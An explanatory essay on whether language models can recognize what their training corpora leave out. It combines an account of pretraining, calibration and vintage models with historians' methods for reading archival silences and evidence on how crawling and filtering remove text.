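# Can language models recognize what their training record leaves out?

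## What a language model learns from and how it shows doubt

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. Nearly everything it can write about comes from its training corpus, a very large collection of existing text. The corpus is the model's record of the world, much as an archive is a historian's record of a period. It covers some people, places and kinds of knowledge at length and others hardly at all.

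Employers in eighteenth-century London wrote about their domestic servants at length, in letters, diaries and household manuals. Servants wrote far less, and less of it survives, so there is less evidence of what they thought of the families they worked for. Much of what remains of their speech is in records like the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where maids and footmen gave evidence. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) assembled a corpus of English from 1700 to 1913 that includes those proceedings. The proceedings make up 0.07% of the corpus, while books from Harvard's library make up 97.7%. People who kept servants surely wrote more of those books than servants did.

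A model that learns from such a corpus will still produce a fluent answer. One question is whether that answer presents the employers' view as fact, or treats the lack of recorded complaints as a sign that servants had none. Another is whether anything in the model's workings or output registers that the servants' side is missing. A third is whether instructions or further training can make it report the gap. The answer to one question doesn't determine the others. A model could present the employers' view as fact while its internal probabilities carried some trace of the gap. It could also learn to add a line about missing voices to every answer without detecting that any were missing.

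### Learning from text

Training begins with pretraining. The developers' software first cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in some models, single characters. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this exercise billions of times. Luo and colleagues' model has 7.24 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and it went through its 54-billion-token corpus a little more than two and a half times.

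A language model picks up grammar, facts and habits of argument because they help it predict the next token, without being told what the text is about. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* described a model trained this way that could translate, summarize and answer questions at a rudimentary level, without training on any of those tasks.

Training rewards a model for matching the text. If the words "the housemaid was" lead to "idle" six times in ten in the corpus, the model with the lowest penalty is the one that gives "idle" a probability of 0.6, however many housemaids were actually idle. If *p(x)* is the probability of a text *x* in the source that the corpus samples, and *q(x)* is the model's probability for it, training pushes down the sum −Σ *p(x)* log *q(x)*, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The formula has no term for whether a text is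 true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses pretraining as the fitting of one probability distribution to another. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans says that this kind of training teaches a model to imitate text, and that saying true things is no part of the goal.

A statement that nobody wrote down has a *p* of zero, whether it is true or false. It adds nothing to the sum, and any probability the model gives it is taken from text that does occur. In practice models generalize, and give reasonable probability to many sentences that were not in their training data because they resemble sentences that were. But this favors sentences that resemble the record, so a model trained on a record that employers wrote will rate an employer's guess about servants as likely.

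Kalai and colleagues prove that this sort of fitting leads to errors even when every sentence in the corpus is true. They derive a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Such errors are usually called hallucinations. A more exact term is confabulation, which means a fluent, plausible account that a model gives where it lacks information.

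Modern corpora include a good deal of writing by historians about who left few papers behind. A model may therefore have learned that servants left few letters in the same way that it learned the boiling point of water. This is useful, but learning about a gap from a text that describes it is different from detecting the gap without such a text.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it sample exchanges, have it produce its own answers, and adjust its parameters to favour answers that people or other models grade highly. According to Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained on public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models, then underwent "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant whose behaviour fits a written statement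 of values.

Post-training can use very little data by comparison. Luo and colleagues post-trained one version of their model on 1,000 examples. Even so, post-training shapes the tone of a model's answers and strongly affects when it declines to answer. It can also cause suppression, in which a model withholds something it has learned or could process. If an answer leaves out servants, the corpus may have lacked them, or post-training may have taught the model to omit them. Adding more servants' letters to the corpus would fix only the first problem. Post-training can also introduce material from outside the corpus. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model of pre-1931 English that was post-trained using grades from a present-day Claude model. An early version answered in listicles after this process.

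### Surprisal, calibration and abstention

Doubt can show in the probabilities that a model computes, whatever it goes on to write. The surprisal of a token is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it, in bits. Imagine a model of eighteenth-century English that meets the words "maid telephoned" (the probabilities are invented):

- maid: probability 1/4, surprisal log₂ 4 = 2 bits
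- telephoned: probability 1/1,024, surprisal log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

The average is 6 bits per word. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, so here it is 2⁶ = 64, the same as when choosing at random among 64 equally likely words.

Measured perplexities vary widely. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model of pre-1840 Chinese that reaches 3.21 bits per character on text held back from training, a perplexity of about 9 with a vocabulary of 27,850 characters. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained only on Classical Chinese had a perplexity of 229 on ordinary prompts in that language and about 28,000 on English. The model's vocabulary has 16,000 tokens, so on English it did worse than picking tokens at random. Perplexities per token are hard to compare between models because models split text into tokens differently.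 Luo and colleagues therefore divide a passage's total surprisal by its length in bytes, which is the same for every model.

Surprisal also rises for reasons other than missing knowledge, such as a misread scan, an odd spelling or a run of proper names. Liu corrects for this by rewriting the test passages in the spelling and punctuation of the corpus, and by dividing the model's surprisal by that of a modern model on the same passage, so that difficulty common to both largely cancels out. No correction removes the need for somebody to supply the text. A model's high surprisal on a housemaid's letter may indicate that its corpus held few like it, but measuring that surprisal requires having the letter.

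A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on questions about a particular group. Kalai and colleagues argue that base models come out of pretraining fairly well calibrated, but they measure how closely the model's probabilities match those of the training text. Their proofs assume that the text contains no errors, a condition a corpus could meet and still leave the servants out. A model that fitted such a corpus perfectly would be calibrated to the text but could be badly wrong about the households.

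Abstention means declining to answer, either because the model lacks the answer or because nobody could have it. Common tests discourage it. Where a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns none, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues blame this scoring for much of the confabulation that survives post-training. Anthropic instead marks answers to factual questions on 41 subjects as right, wrong or declined. But when the record is lopsided, abstaining also withholds what is known. A good deal is known about London households, for example, so a better answer would give what the sources support and say whose sources they are.

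### Knowledge cutoffs and vintage models

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training corpus ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a cutoff of January 2026 for a model the company released on June 9 of that year, so the model learned nothing about events in the months between. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models together with their training data, explains in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that even a fresh crawl of the web contains many outdated pages, and that a model's effective cutoff on a given subject may be well before the official one. Liu points out that a base model cannot report its own cutoff.

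Some researchers deliberately choose an early cutoff date and train what Evans calls a vintage model, which learns from scratch and only from text written before that date. The cutoff can still be fairly recent. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes a series with monthly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, meant for research in finance and the social sciences that knowledge of later events would bias. Other projects use much earlier cutoffs. Levine and colleagues' model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, did the same on a smaller scale for Polish printed between 1800 and 1918.

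These models are useful for studying absence because other sources record the events their training text leaves out. A researcher can describe an event from after 1930 to talkie and see whether the output treats it as unfamiliar, denies it or invents a history for it. Nobody can fully grade a model's account of what servants thought but never recorded, because nobody can list those thoughts.

Telling a modern model to pretend that the year is 1913 is a poor substitute for using a vintage model. The later knowledge is still in the modern model's parameters, and Göttlich, Loibner and Voth say in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove it. Kocur writes that a vintage model "has no posterior knowledge to suppress."

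In practice, some text from after the cutoff gets into the corpus. Liu first dated Chinese books by the earliest dynasty name in their opening lines. Because the writer Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, shares his surname with the Liang dynasty of 502–557, this method dated his collected works to that dynasty and admitted them. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, which Levine and colleagues attribute to imperfect filtering. A correct answer about the years after a cutoff may therefore come from contamination, and anyone who uses such a model to study ignorance has to check for it. A cutoff also doesn't make a model answer consistently as if it were in the final year of its data. The essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that talkie named Herbert Hoover as the current American president in one answer and James Buchanan, who left office in 1861,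 in another.

A missing future is in some ways an easier gap than the missing servants, because it begins at the same date for every subject and the corpus offers little in its place. On servants, the corpus is full of confident statements by other people, so a model that handles a blank well could still handle this one-sided account badly. Vintage models contain both kinds of gap. Göttlich and colleagues report a warning from their workshop that such models inherit the unevenness of what archives kept, what libraries digitized and which languages dominate. Evans adds in *Vintage Large Language Models* that diaries and recorded conversations from 1700 favour certain groups, and that much of the practical engineering knowledge of 1800 was probably never written down. Historians call such absences archival silences, and there are no known answers against which to test any model on them, vintage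 or otherwise.

### Stored knowledge and supplied documents

A model's stored knowledge is in its parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. Most assistants can now also use documents that a user pastes into the prompt, and they may search the web or a database for more information before answering. Anthropic lists a context limit of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5, enough for several long novels.

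Documents may contain information that a model has not stored. A housemaid's letters, for example, may lie unscanned in a county record office, absent from every training corpus, until a historian transcribes them into a prompt. A model may also have stored information that a document lacks. If a household account book omits the kitchen staff's wages, the model may fill the blank from the plentiful information it has stored about what kitchen staff usually earned, without indicating that it has done so. Search is a limited remedy. It can easily find last week's news, but it mostly reaches the same digitized text that corpora draw on, so it will not find letters that nobody scanned.

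Researchers classify errors in the same way. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adopts an existing distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied text or the instructions. Its experiments use short factual questions and supply no documents, and Anthropic likewise switches off online lookup for its questions on 41 subjects. These tests measure stored knowledge and provide little evidence of how well a model reads a defective document.

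"Detecting a gap" covers several abilities, and a model may have one without the others. A model needs only some signal from its parameters, such as high surprisal, to register that a subject is unfamiliar. To find that a set of minutes lacks a page, it has to compare the document with what minutes normally contain. It has to know who else lived in the house to recognize that the servants are missing from a family's history. Estimating how much of the servants' side is lost is harder still, because it depends on how likely anyone was to write such things down and how likely the paper was to survive.

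## How historians find what an archive leaves out

A county record office may hold no letters from housemaids because housemaids wrote few, or because an archivist threw them away. Historians call both cases archival silences, meaning that real people, events or views are missing from a record because of how people made or kept it. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary defines an archival silence as a gap resulting from the "unintentional or purposeful absence or distortion of documentation". "Distortion" covers cases like the London servants, whom their employers' letters mention constantly but only as the employers saw them. One writer quoted in the dictionary adds that some communities choose to keep their papers out of archives.

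The dictionary credits much of the thinking behind the term to the Haitian anthropologist and historian Michel-Rolph Trouillot, in *Silencing the Past* (1995), although he did not use the exact phrase. For Trouillot, silence is something people do to a fact or a person, as a silencer silences a gun.

### Four moments at which silences enter

Trouillot argues that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to build narratives, and when they decide in retrospect what mattered. These moments overlap in real time, and he offers them as conceptual tools, not as a description of how any one history was produced. He separates them because a remedy for silences that arose at one moment may not work for those that arose at another.

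Trouillot's main example is Colonel Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an enslaved man, probably from the Congo, who commanded rebels in the uprising that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in August 1791 and ended with Haitian independence in 1804. In 1802 a French army landed with secret orders to restore slavery. The leading Black generals, among them Henry Christophe, surrendered and for some months fought on the French side. Sans Souci spent less than a month in the French ranks before he defected and fought both the French and the generals. When the generals changed sides again, he refused to serve under men he thought half-hearted about freedom. Christophe invited him to a meeting, where Christophe's soldiers bayoneted him. Trouillot calls the fighting between Sans Souci and the generals the "war within the war". About ten years later Christophe, by then king of northern Haiti, built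 a palace and named it Sans Souci.

Some gaps in an archive arise when the sources are first written. Trouillot explains in *The Three Faces of Sans Souci* that Caribbean planters and overseers often left a newborn slave out of the plantation register because so many infants died, and they could add the child later. This was a sensible accounting habit rather than carelessness, since births affected the supply of labour, and the planters had nothing to hide. Such a gap is a structural omission, one that comes from a regular feature of record-keeping rather than from chance loss. A historian who knows the habit also knows which births are missing, namely those of children who died young, even though no register names them.

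Assembling an archive creates further silences. In the papers of General Donatien Rochambeau, who took over the French command, more than fifty entries concern a minor French general called Fressinet. Eleven concern Christophe, and only one concerns Sans Souci, who forced both the French and their local allies to change tactics in mid-campaign. The count doesn't show whether French officers wrote little about Sans Souci or somebody kept little of what they wrote. The collection's history doesn't settle the question either, because the University of Florida bought the papers from Sotheby's and no record explains how Sotheby's got them.

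Trouillot's evidence for the retrieval of facts is his own chapter. Since the late eighteenth century, published works had identified Sans Souci as an early leader and a high-ranking officer, but most writers who mentioned him left out his rank, his origin and even his first name. Trouillot found no new documents and told the story entirely from memoirs, published accounts and earlier histories that exist in multiple copies. He gave the war within the war its own section, while others had scattered its events through the story of the war against France.

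Historians also judge which facts are significant. Several foreign writers said the palace was named after Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam. Hubert Cole, a biographer of Christophe, knew about the murdered colonel and still treated the shared name as a coincidence. Haitian historians passed over the colonel for a different reason, which was that a war among the liberators spoiled the national epic. One of them, Beaubrun Ardouin, described Christophe staring Sans Souci down and concluded that the "Barbarian was defeated."

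Trouillot argues in *An Unthinkable History* that the revolution as a whole was silenced in a similar way. In 1790 a colonist named La Barre wrote to his wife that a slave revolt was impossible and that "Freedom for Negroes is a chimera." When news of the uprising reached Paris the next year, Jean-Pierre Brissot, a founder of an antislavery society, argued in the assembly that the news had to be false, since fifty thousand slaves could never have gathered so fast and acted together. Once people could no longer deny the uprising, they assumed that royalists, British agents or free people of colour must have organized it.

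Trouillot finds both reactions again in later scholarship. General works erase the revolution. A Penguin dictionary of modern history covering 1789 to 1945, for example, has no entry for Haiti or Saint-Domingue. Specialists, he argues, tend to banalize it by explaining each event separately until nothing revolutionary remains. In one of their first negotiations with French representatives, the rebel leaders asked for three days a week to work their own gardens and for an end to the whip. Trouillot writes that most historians of the subject know of these demands but pass over them while they search for outside influences.

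More documents would not have fixed this. Adding text to an archive, or to a model's training corpus, helps where nobody made or kept a source, but much less where writers had the facts and left them out because they thought them unimportant.

### Reading against the grain

Reading against the grain means using a document to learn what its author did not intend to record, often about people the author ignored or opposed. Ranajit Guha's essay "The Prose of Counter-Insurgency" is a classic account of the problem of relying on such documents. It deals with peasant revolts in India under British rule. Most of what historians know about these revolts comes from the people who put them down.

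Guha starts with the purpose of the reports that people wrote during a revolt or straight after it, which was to inform the government and help it decide what to do. He calls these reports primary discourse, and he considers them official in a broad sense because their writers included planters, missionaries, landlords and moneylenders as well as soldiers and administrators. The rebels' own words appear in the files, but usually because an administrator on the other side selected them and enclosed them with an official letter to support an argument.

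Historians who relied on this material adopted its picture of the peasant. Some describe revolts as breaking out like storms, spreading like forest fires and infecting like epidemics. Others list causes such as hunger or forced labour and treat the revolt as a reflex. Both approaches leave out the peasants' reasoning, and in Guha's terms Cause takes the place of Reason. In *Some Aspects of the Historiography of Colonial India*, Guha argues more broadly that histories equating politics with the institutions the British introduced leave out the politics of the people altogether.

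The same files contain evidence against the theory that peasants revolted by reflex. Before the risings at Rangpur in 1783 and Barasat in 1831, and the Santal rebellion of 1855, peasants tried petitions, deputations or other forms of appeal. Some revolts followed long consultations among local representatives. Guha infers that these people knew what they stood to lose and chose to rebel. The inference is strong because officials who filed a petition had no interest in proving that peasants could deliberate.

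Another technique is to reverse the value judgments in official terms. Seminar's *The rumour of Maoism* describes Guha's argument that this was often enough. *Badmashes*, or bad characters, were peasant militants. A "dacoit village", literally a village of bandits, was one where everybody had joined the resistance, and "contagion" most likely meant solidarity. This can work because each term combines an observation with a judgment. An officer who reported contagion had probably noticed the revolt spreading from village to village, and a historian can keep that observation while discarding the comparison to disease.

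The Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg faced a similar problem with the records of the Inquisition, the Church courts that tried people for heresy and witchcraft. Describing Ginzburg's method in *From Archives to Algorithms*, Skarpelis (2026) writes that these files show the inquisitor's questions far more clearly than the defendant's view of the world. The useful passages are those where the inquisitor's control slipped and the defendant contradicted, hesitated or used a word in an unexpected sense.

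Ginzburg's book *The Night Battles* examines inquisition records from Friuli, in north-eastern Italy. From the 1570s, peasants there told inquisitors that they went out at night in spirit, armed with fennel stalks, to fight witches for the harvest. The inquisitors were looking for devil worship and did not know what to make of this. Their confusion makes the testimony valuable, because they could hardly have suggested an answer they didn't understand. Over the following decades, the confessions drifted towards the standard witches' sabbath. These later confessions fit the inquisitors' questions much better, so they are weaker evidence of what the peasants had believed.

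In an essay on clues, Ginzburg compares this kind of reasoning to the work of Giovanni Morelli, a nineteenth-century art expert who attributed paintings by their earlobes and fingernails. Painters give such details little thought, so they tend to paint them by habit. Skarpelis takes from Ginzburg a general suspicion of documents that look too consistent, but warns against applying the whole method to AI-generated text. A slip in an inquisition record can be traced to a person who was in the room, whereas an oddity in generated text points to the limits of the model or the make-up of its training data. Although this information isn't testimony, it may be exactly what someone studying a corpus wants.

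### Reading along the grain

Ann Laura Stoler, an anthropologist who works on the Dutch East Indies, argued in *Along the Archival Grain* (2009) that scholars were too quick to read against the grain because they assumed they already knew which way the grain ran. Stoler first asks what the record-keepers took for granted, which categories gave them trouble, and what they kept coming back to. The Dutch officials in her book often seem unsure of themselves as rulers and unable to settle who counted as European.

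La Barre's letter shows why the order matters. Trouillot accepts that La Barre believed what he wrote, whereas someone reading the letter directly against the grain might call it a lie or take its repeated assurances as a sign of fear. Most colonists did not think the enslaved could imagine freedom, and that belief shaped their paperwork. They explained every runaway as a separate case, blaming a cruel master for one and too little food for another. At the same time, they produced a mass of laws and advice for curbing the resistance they denied existed.

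A historian who understands this expects the files to contain many individual runaways with private motives and nothing under the heading of resistance. The pattern appears only when someone puts the cases together. As Trouillot remarks, even if all the separate explanations were true, they would do little to explain why people kept running away. Reading along the grain thus gives historians knowledge they need to read against it. Similarly, they need to know that planters waited to register babies before they draw conclusions from a register that lists few of them.

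### The method as five questions

Historians rarely set their practice out as a checklist, and experienced ones ask several of these questions at once. Still, most of what Guha, Ginzburg and Stoler do with a single document comes down to the following:

1. Who made this document, and what did they need it for?
2. What would they have had no reason to record, or no wish to?
3. Which words carry their judgement as well as their observations?
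4. Which incidental details reveal something the maker was not trying to show?
5. Which source, made by someone else for another purpose, could confirm or contradict the inference?

Communities of escaped slaves in colonial Latin America are a hard case for historians trying to find what an archive leaves out. Ben Vinson III, a historian of colonial Mexico writing in Perspectives Daily (2026), notes that such communities were widespread, that some grew large enough to negotiate privileges with the government, and that a few became recognized towns. Yet the colonial records focus on the concerns of officials and landowners. Many of the runaways could not write, and they had less access to scribes than others did.

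One document that comes near this world is the confession that Nicolasa de las Nieves, a washerwoman and servant, made to the Inquisition in 1710. She was born free but grew up among slaves, and people treated her as a slave and forced her to marry one. The couple escaped from their sugar mill and made a new life, but then he left her. She lived with another partner for ten years and eventually remarried. Because her first marriage had never ended, the court sentenced her to banishment, lashes and a term in a notorious women's prison in Mexico City.

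The tribunal made the file to deal with an offence against marriage, so it contains a lot about Nicolasa's marriages. Autobiographical confessions were a familiar part of such proceedings, but the inquisitors had little reason to ask how two fugitives ate, who hid them, or whether they spent time among other runaways. Nicolasa also had good reason to protect anyone who had helped. If her confession doesn't mention a runaway settlement, we can therefore infer almost nothing about whether she ever saw one. An omission is stronger evidence when the record would have been likely to include the missing information.

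The historian next examines the words in the record. The charge of marrying twice presupposes that the first wedding, at the mill, was a real marriage, though by her account she was forced into it. "Runaway" likewise presupposes an owner. Her husband was legally a runaway, but a free woman has no owner to run away from. Guha's reversal of values would not help much here. The historian instead needs to sort the terms by whether they are the court's, the mill owner's or hers.

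Some details of her story are also more reliable than others. The forced wedding helped her case, so a careful reader will rely on it a little less. Her escape and her ten years of living with someone outside marriage, which the Church also condemned, did not help her, and people seldom invent admissions that harm them. Her childhood may be the most revealing detail. The charge did not depend on it, and it suggests that a legally free girl could grow up as a slave in practice, which a list of people by legal status would not show.

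Other records could test this account. A baptismal entry might confirm that she was free, and marriage registers might contain both weddings. The mill's inventory would be the best test, because if it listed Nicolasa among the slaves, an owner whose interests were opposed to hers would have supported her account of how people treated her. Without such a match, the confession supports only the modest conclusion that, in at least one place, the line between free and enslaved was less secure in practice than in law, and a couple could leave a sugar mill and start another life elsewhere. It doesn't justify describing a community of runaways or what she felt about either husband.

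Historians can ask the same questions of official letters about the communities themselves. A governor who granted privileges to a runaway settlement would describe the grant as prudent or merciful, but he would also incidentally record that the government had bargained. Governments don't usually bargain with bands they can easily disperse, so the grant is evidence of the settlement's strength, whatever insulting names the governor used for its people. Trouillot notes that in Jamaica and the Guianas such dealings gradually undermined the planters' view of slaves as submissive. Historians could reasonably check a settlement's strength against military accounts from failed expeditions.

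Most of these questions can be answered with only the document and a good general knowledge of the period, which a language model may well have. But the question about an independent source requires the mill's inventory, which general knowledge cannot supply.

### The danger of over-reading

Readers can find whatever they hope to find in a gap in the record, because it has no words to limit what they can plausibly make of it. Guha's reversal is open to the same objection, even though it starts from words. If "bandit" always means rebel, no document could ever show that a village had bandits, and some villages surely did.

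Whole schools of historians have read their own politics into the same peasant risings. Vinay Lal describes how colonial historians saw the risings as a problem of law and order, while nationalist historians saw an immature form of nationalism or socialism. Guha similarly accused historians of projecting their own consciousness onto the people they study. Lal admires Guha's book on the subject but calls it "not always compelling".

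In the 1790s, Black militiamen in Puebla asked the king not to put white officers over them, and wrote, "Although somos pardo in color, we are noble" (*somos* means "we are" and *pardo* means "brown"). Vinson has noticed such phrases for decades and suspects that they sometimes express a shared Black identity. But a scribe or notary may have supplied the wording, and he asks whether the men were "actually saying anything" by it. He now hopes to use software to compare millions of uses of *somos* by region, class, caste and type of document. This comparison is a proper control, because if white petitioners who used the same notaries wrote "although we are poor" just as often, the phrase would be little more than a convention of petitions.

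Trouillot's own explanation of the palace's name should be checked in the same way. He thinks Christophe named it after Colonel Sans Souci in a kind of ritual, to absorb a defeated enemy. A map of 1786 shows that the plantation where the colonel died lay next to the one where the palace later stood, which makes coincidence hard to believe. Trouillot also cites a tradition from Dahomey, in West Africa, about a king who killed a rival, built a palace over the body and named it after him. Christophe kept a troop of soldiers called the Royal-Dahomets at the palace, so he may have known the story. The story is weaker evidence than the map because it shows only that the idea was available to him.

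There are silences on both sides of the argument, and Trouillot treats them differently. Karl Ritter, a German-speaking geographer, drew the palace eight days after Christophe's death and described it at length without mentioning Potsdam. Trouillot calls this the strongest evidence against a strong link with Frederick's palace. Pamphile de Lacroix, a French general who knew both Christophe and the colonel, recorded a conversation with one about the other, and sixty pages later named the palace without remarking on the coincidence. Trouillot concludes that Christophe had succeeded in erasing his rival. A sceptic could answer that de Lacroix saw no connection because there was none. The map, rather than anything in the silences themselves, justifies treating them differently, because it is independent evidence for the colonel, while the case for Potsdam has only some vague architectural similarities.

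Historians have several ways to check such readings, and Trouillot uses most of them. He argues that not just any fiction can pass for history, partly because buildings, bodies, censuses and diaries limit what anyone can claim. He also sets out the rival explanations and names the writers who held them. Some scholars deliberately go further, as Saidiya Hartman does with "critical fabulation", an openly imaginative way of writing about lives the archive barely records. Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak questions whether the voices of the most subordinate people can be recovered at all.

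The most useful safeguard may be to give a convenient fact no more weight than the evidence supports. Some time before 1827, the plantation where Sans Souci died was renamed La Victoire, "the victory". The new name would support Trouillot's theory if Christophe had chosen it. Trouillot mentions it in a footnote as possible corroboration, and adds that nobody knows whether the name changed during Christophe's reign or in the seven years after his death.

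## How a training corpus comes to leave things out

Every training corpus starts from records that already leave things out, and the people who build it leave out more. Trouillot found four moments at which silences enter a history. For a corpus, it helps to count six points at which a piece of human experience can be lost. Perhaps nobody wrote it down. If somebody did, the paper may not have survived, or nobody may have scanned it. A scan may be stored where crawlers, the programs that gather web pages, can't copy it. Developers may collect the text and then filter it out. Text that remains may be too rare, relative to the rest of the corpus, to affect the model much.

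Because losses multiply across stages, a moderate loss at each stage can produce a large loss overall. If one group's experience is half as likely as another's to get through each of the first five stages, it is 1/32 as likely to reach the corpus.

Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, argue that training datasets are informal archives. Archivists judge which documents are worth keeping, which they call appraisal, and developers do much the same when they decide which web pages are good enough to train on. But archivists are expected to record their reasons, while developers appraise with software, mainly to improve a model's performance, and usually publish little about why. For its WebText dataset, OpenAI took pages that Reddit users had linked to and given at least three points, so those users decided what counted as good writing without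 having been asked to.

### Experience that never becomes digital text

Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little text on the platforms that corpora draw on, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and far more text than that number would suggest. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) starts from this contrast and compares 7,613 living languages on two scores. The first is strength in daily life, based on the number of native speakers and whether children still learn the language. The second is digital presence in sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. About 27% of the languages are above the median for strength but below the median for digital presence. Many of these are in formerly colonized regions, and Khanna and Li blame institutions that paid for keyboards, spell-checkers and archives in some languages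 but not others.

The study describes this group as some 2,000 languages with millions of speakers, but its method cannot show that. Most languages are small, so a language can have more speakers than the median and still have far fewer than a million. The study also counts only public text, so it misses what Javanese speakers write to each other on WhatsApp. Many of them also write in Indonesian, so part of their experience may reach a corpus in that language, but what people only say aloud in Javanese does not.

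English corpora also leave out speech, because transcripts of ordinary conversation are seldom online. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) searched 12 mostly English corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from an April 2019 web crawl, about 12% of the documents that the paper's classifier identified as African American Language shared runs of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics.

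Nobody can say how much writing people have thrown away, because counting it would take a list of what once existed. Such lists are rare, though an office may have kept its register of incoming letters after burning the letters. Desai and colleagues point out that a training dataset could become the only surviving copy of a web page that its owner has deleted. The pages in C4, from April 2019, are unlikely to disappear because so many people have copied the dataset, but pages from other months may be lost.

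Much of what survives on paper has never been scanned. A 2010 study of English vocabulary used more than five million digitized books, roughly 4% of all books ever published according to *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025). That figure is old and covers only the books in that study, but books are the easy case to digitize because libraries hold and catalogue them.

*AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes the diary of Setsuko S., who was 16 in 1944 and worked in an airplane factory in the Japanese countryside while she went to school. Her August 20 entry responds to a newspaper story about the Japanese civilians who killed themselves at the end of the Battle of Saipan. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and it is not online. Such diaries were common because schools set them as homework, but publishers have seldom reprinted them. The omission is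 therefore structural and covers a whole class of documents.

Sand, a historian of Japan, asked three chatbots what Setsuko had written about Saipan. DeepSeek correctly replied that it knew of no verifiable record. ChatGPT invented quotations. Gemini described her as a typist on Saipan, which she never visited, and began the diary it made up for her with words that popular accounts of the battle quote from an unidentified Japanese soldier. One question to each chatbot is little evidence of how often this happens. The content of the errors is more informative, because most English text that connects Saipan with Japan is about the battle, and the invented diaries put her in the middle of it.

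### Pages that crawlers do not collect

If Setsuko's family put a scan online, a crawler would still need to find it and have permission to copy it. Many publishers now refuse that permission. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on state media, meaning news outlets that governments own, fund or heavily influence. The researchers searched FineWeb, a corpus of English web pages crawled between 2013 and 2025, and its multilingual companion FineWeb-2. They then sorted the outlets by whether a government controls what they publish, counting the BBC as independent and Russia's RT as controlled.

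In the English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013. Their share was still about 60% in mid-2024, then rose to 93% in 2025. It jumped because independent outlets' pages fell several-fold as publishers opted out of crawling, while the number of controlled pages changed far less.

Part of the rise comes from how outlets are labeled. Li and colleagues apply 2025 labels to every year, and in 2025 their source reclassified the American agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled. With 2022 labels, the share still climbs from 33% to 82%. State media, independent and controlled together, made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the effect on an English model is probably small. A broadcaster that blocks crawlers is also making a choice about its own work, as communities do when they keep their papers out of archives.

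### What filters remove

Developers discard most of the text in a web crawl. The crudest filter is a word blocklist, such as the one C4's developers used to drop every page containing any word on a list of mostly sexual terms, whatever the page was about. Toxicity classifiers instead score a text for hatefulness or abuse. A quality filter is usually a classifier trained to distinguish a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages, and it discards pages that look too unlike that source. This can remove conversational writing as well as spam.

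Dodge and colleagues showed in 2021 that C4's blocklist was most likely to remove text about sexual minorities and text in African American and Hispanic-aligned English. Deas and colleagues later found that the blocklist cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. The number of documents that their classifier assigned to African American Language fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. Gururangan and colleagues in 2022 and Lucy and colleagues in 2024 found social and geographic biases in other filters.

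The 37% figure is less reliable than it looks, because three native speakers who checked a sample of the C4 documents picked out by the classifier found features of the variety in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Still, 13 of the 16 newer filters in the same study were more likely to keep mainstream white English than the variety. Most of the 16 also rated transcripts of real conversation above tweets and lyrics, so they would have kept the most natural speech if the web had contained any. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

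In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters over samples of a 2024 web crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonized countries and for related minorities in the West.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
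| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Quality filters remove many times more than word lists, which get most of the criticism, and they remove more mentions of men than of women. The higher figures for women in the first two rows are partly a result of the filters working as intended. Among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. The audit counts only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database made up largely of notable people and things, so it would miss a London housemaid or Setsuko even if the filters removed mentions of them.

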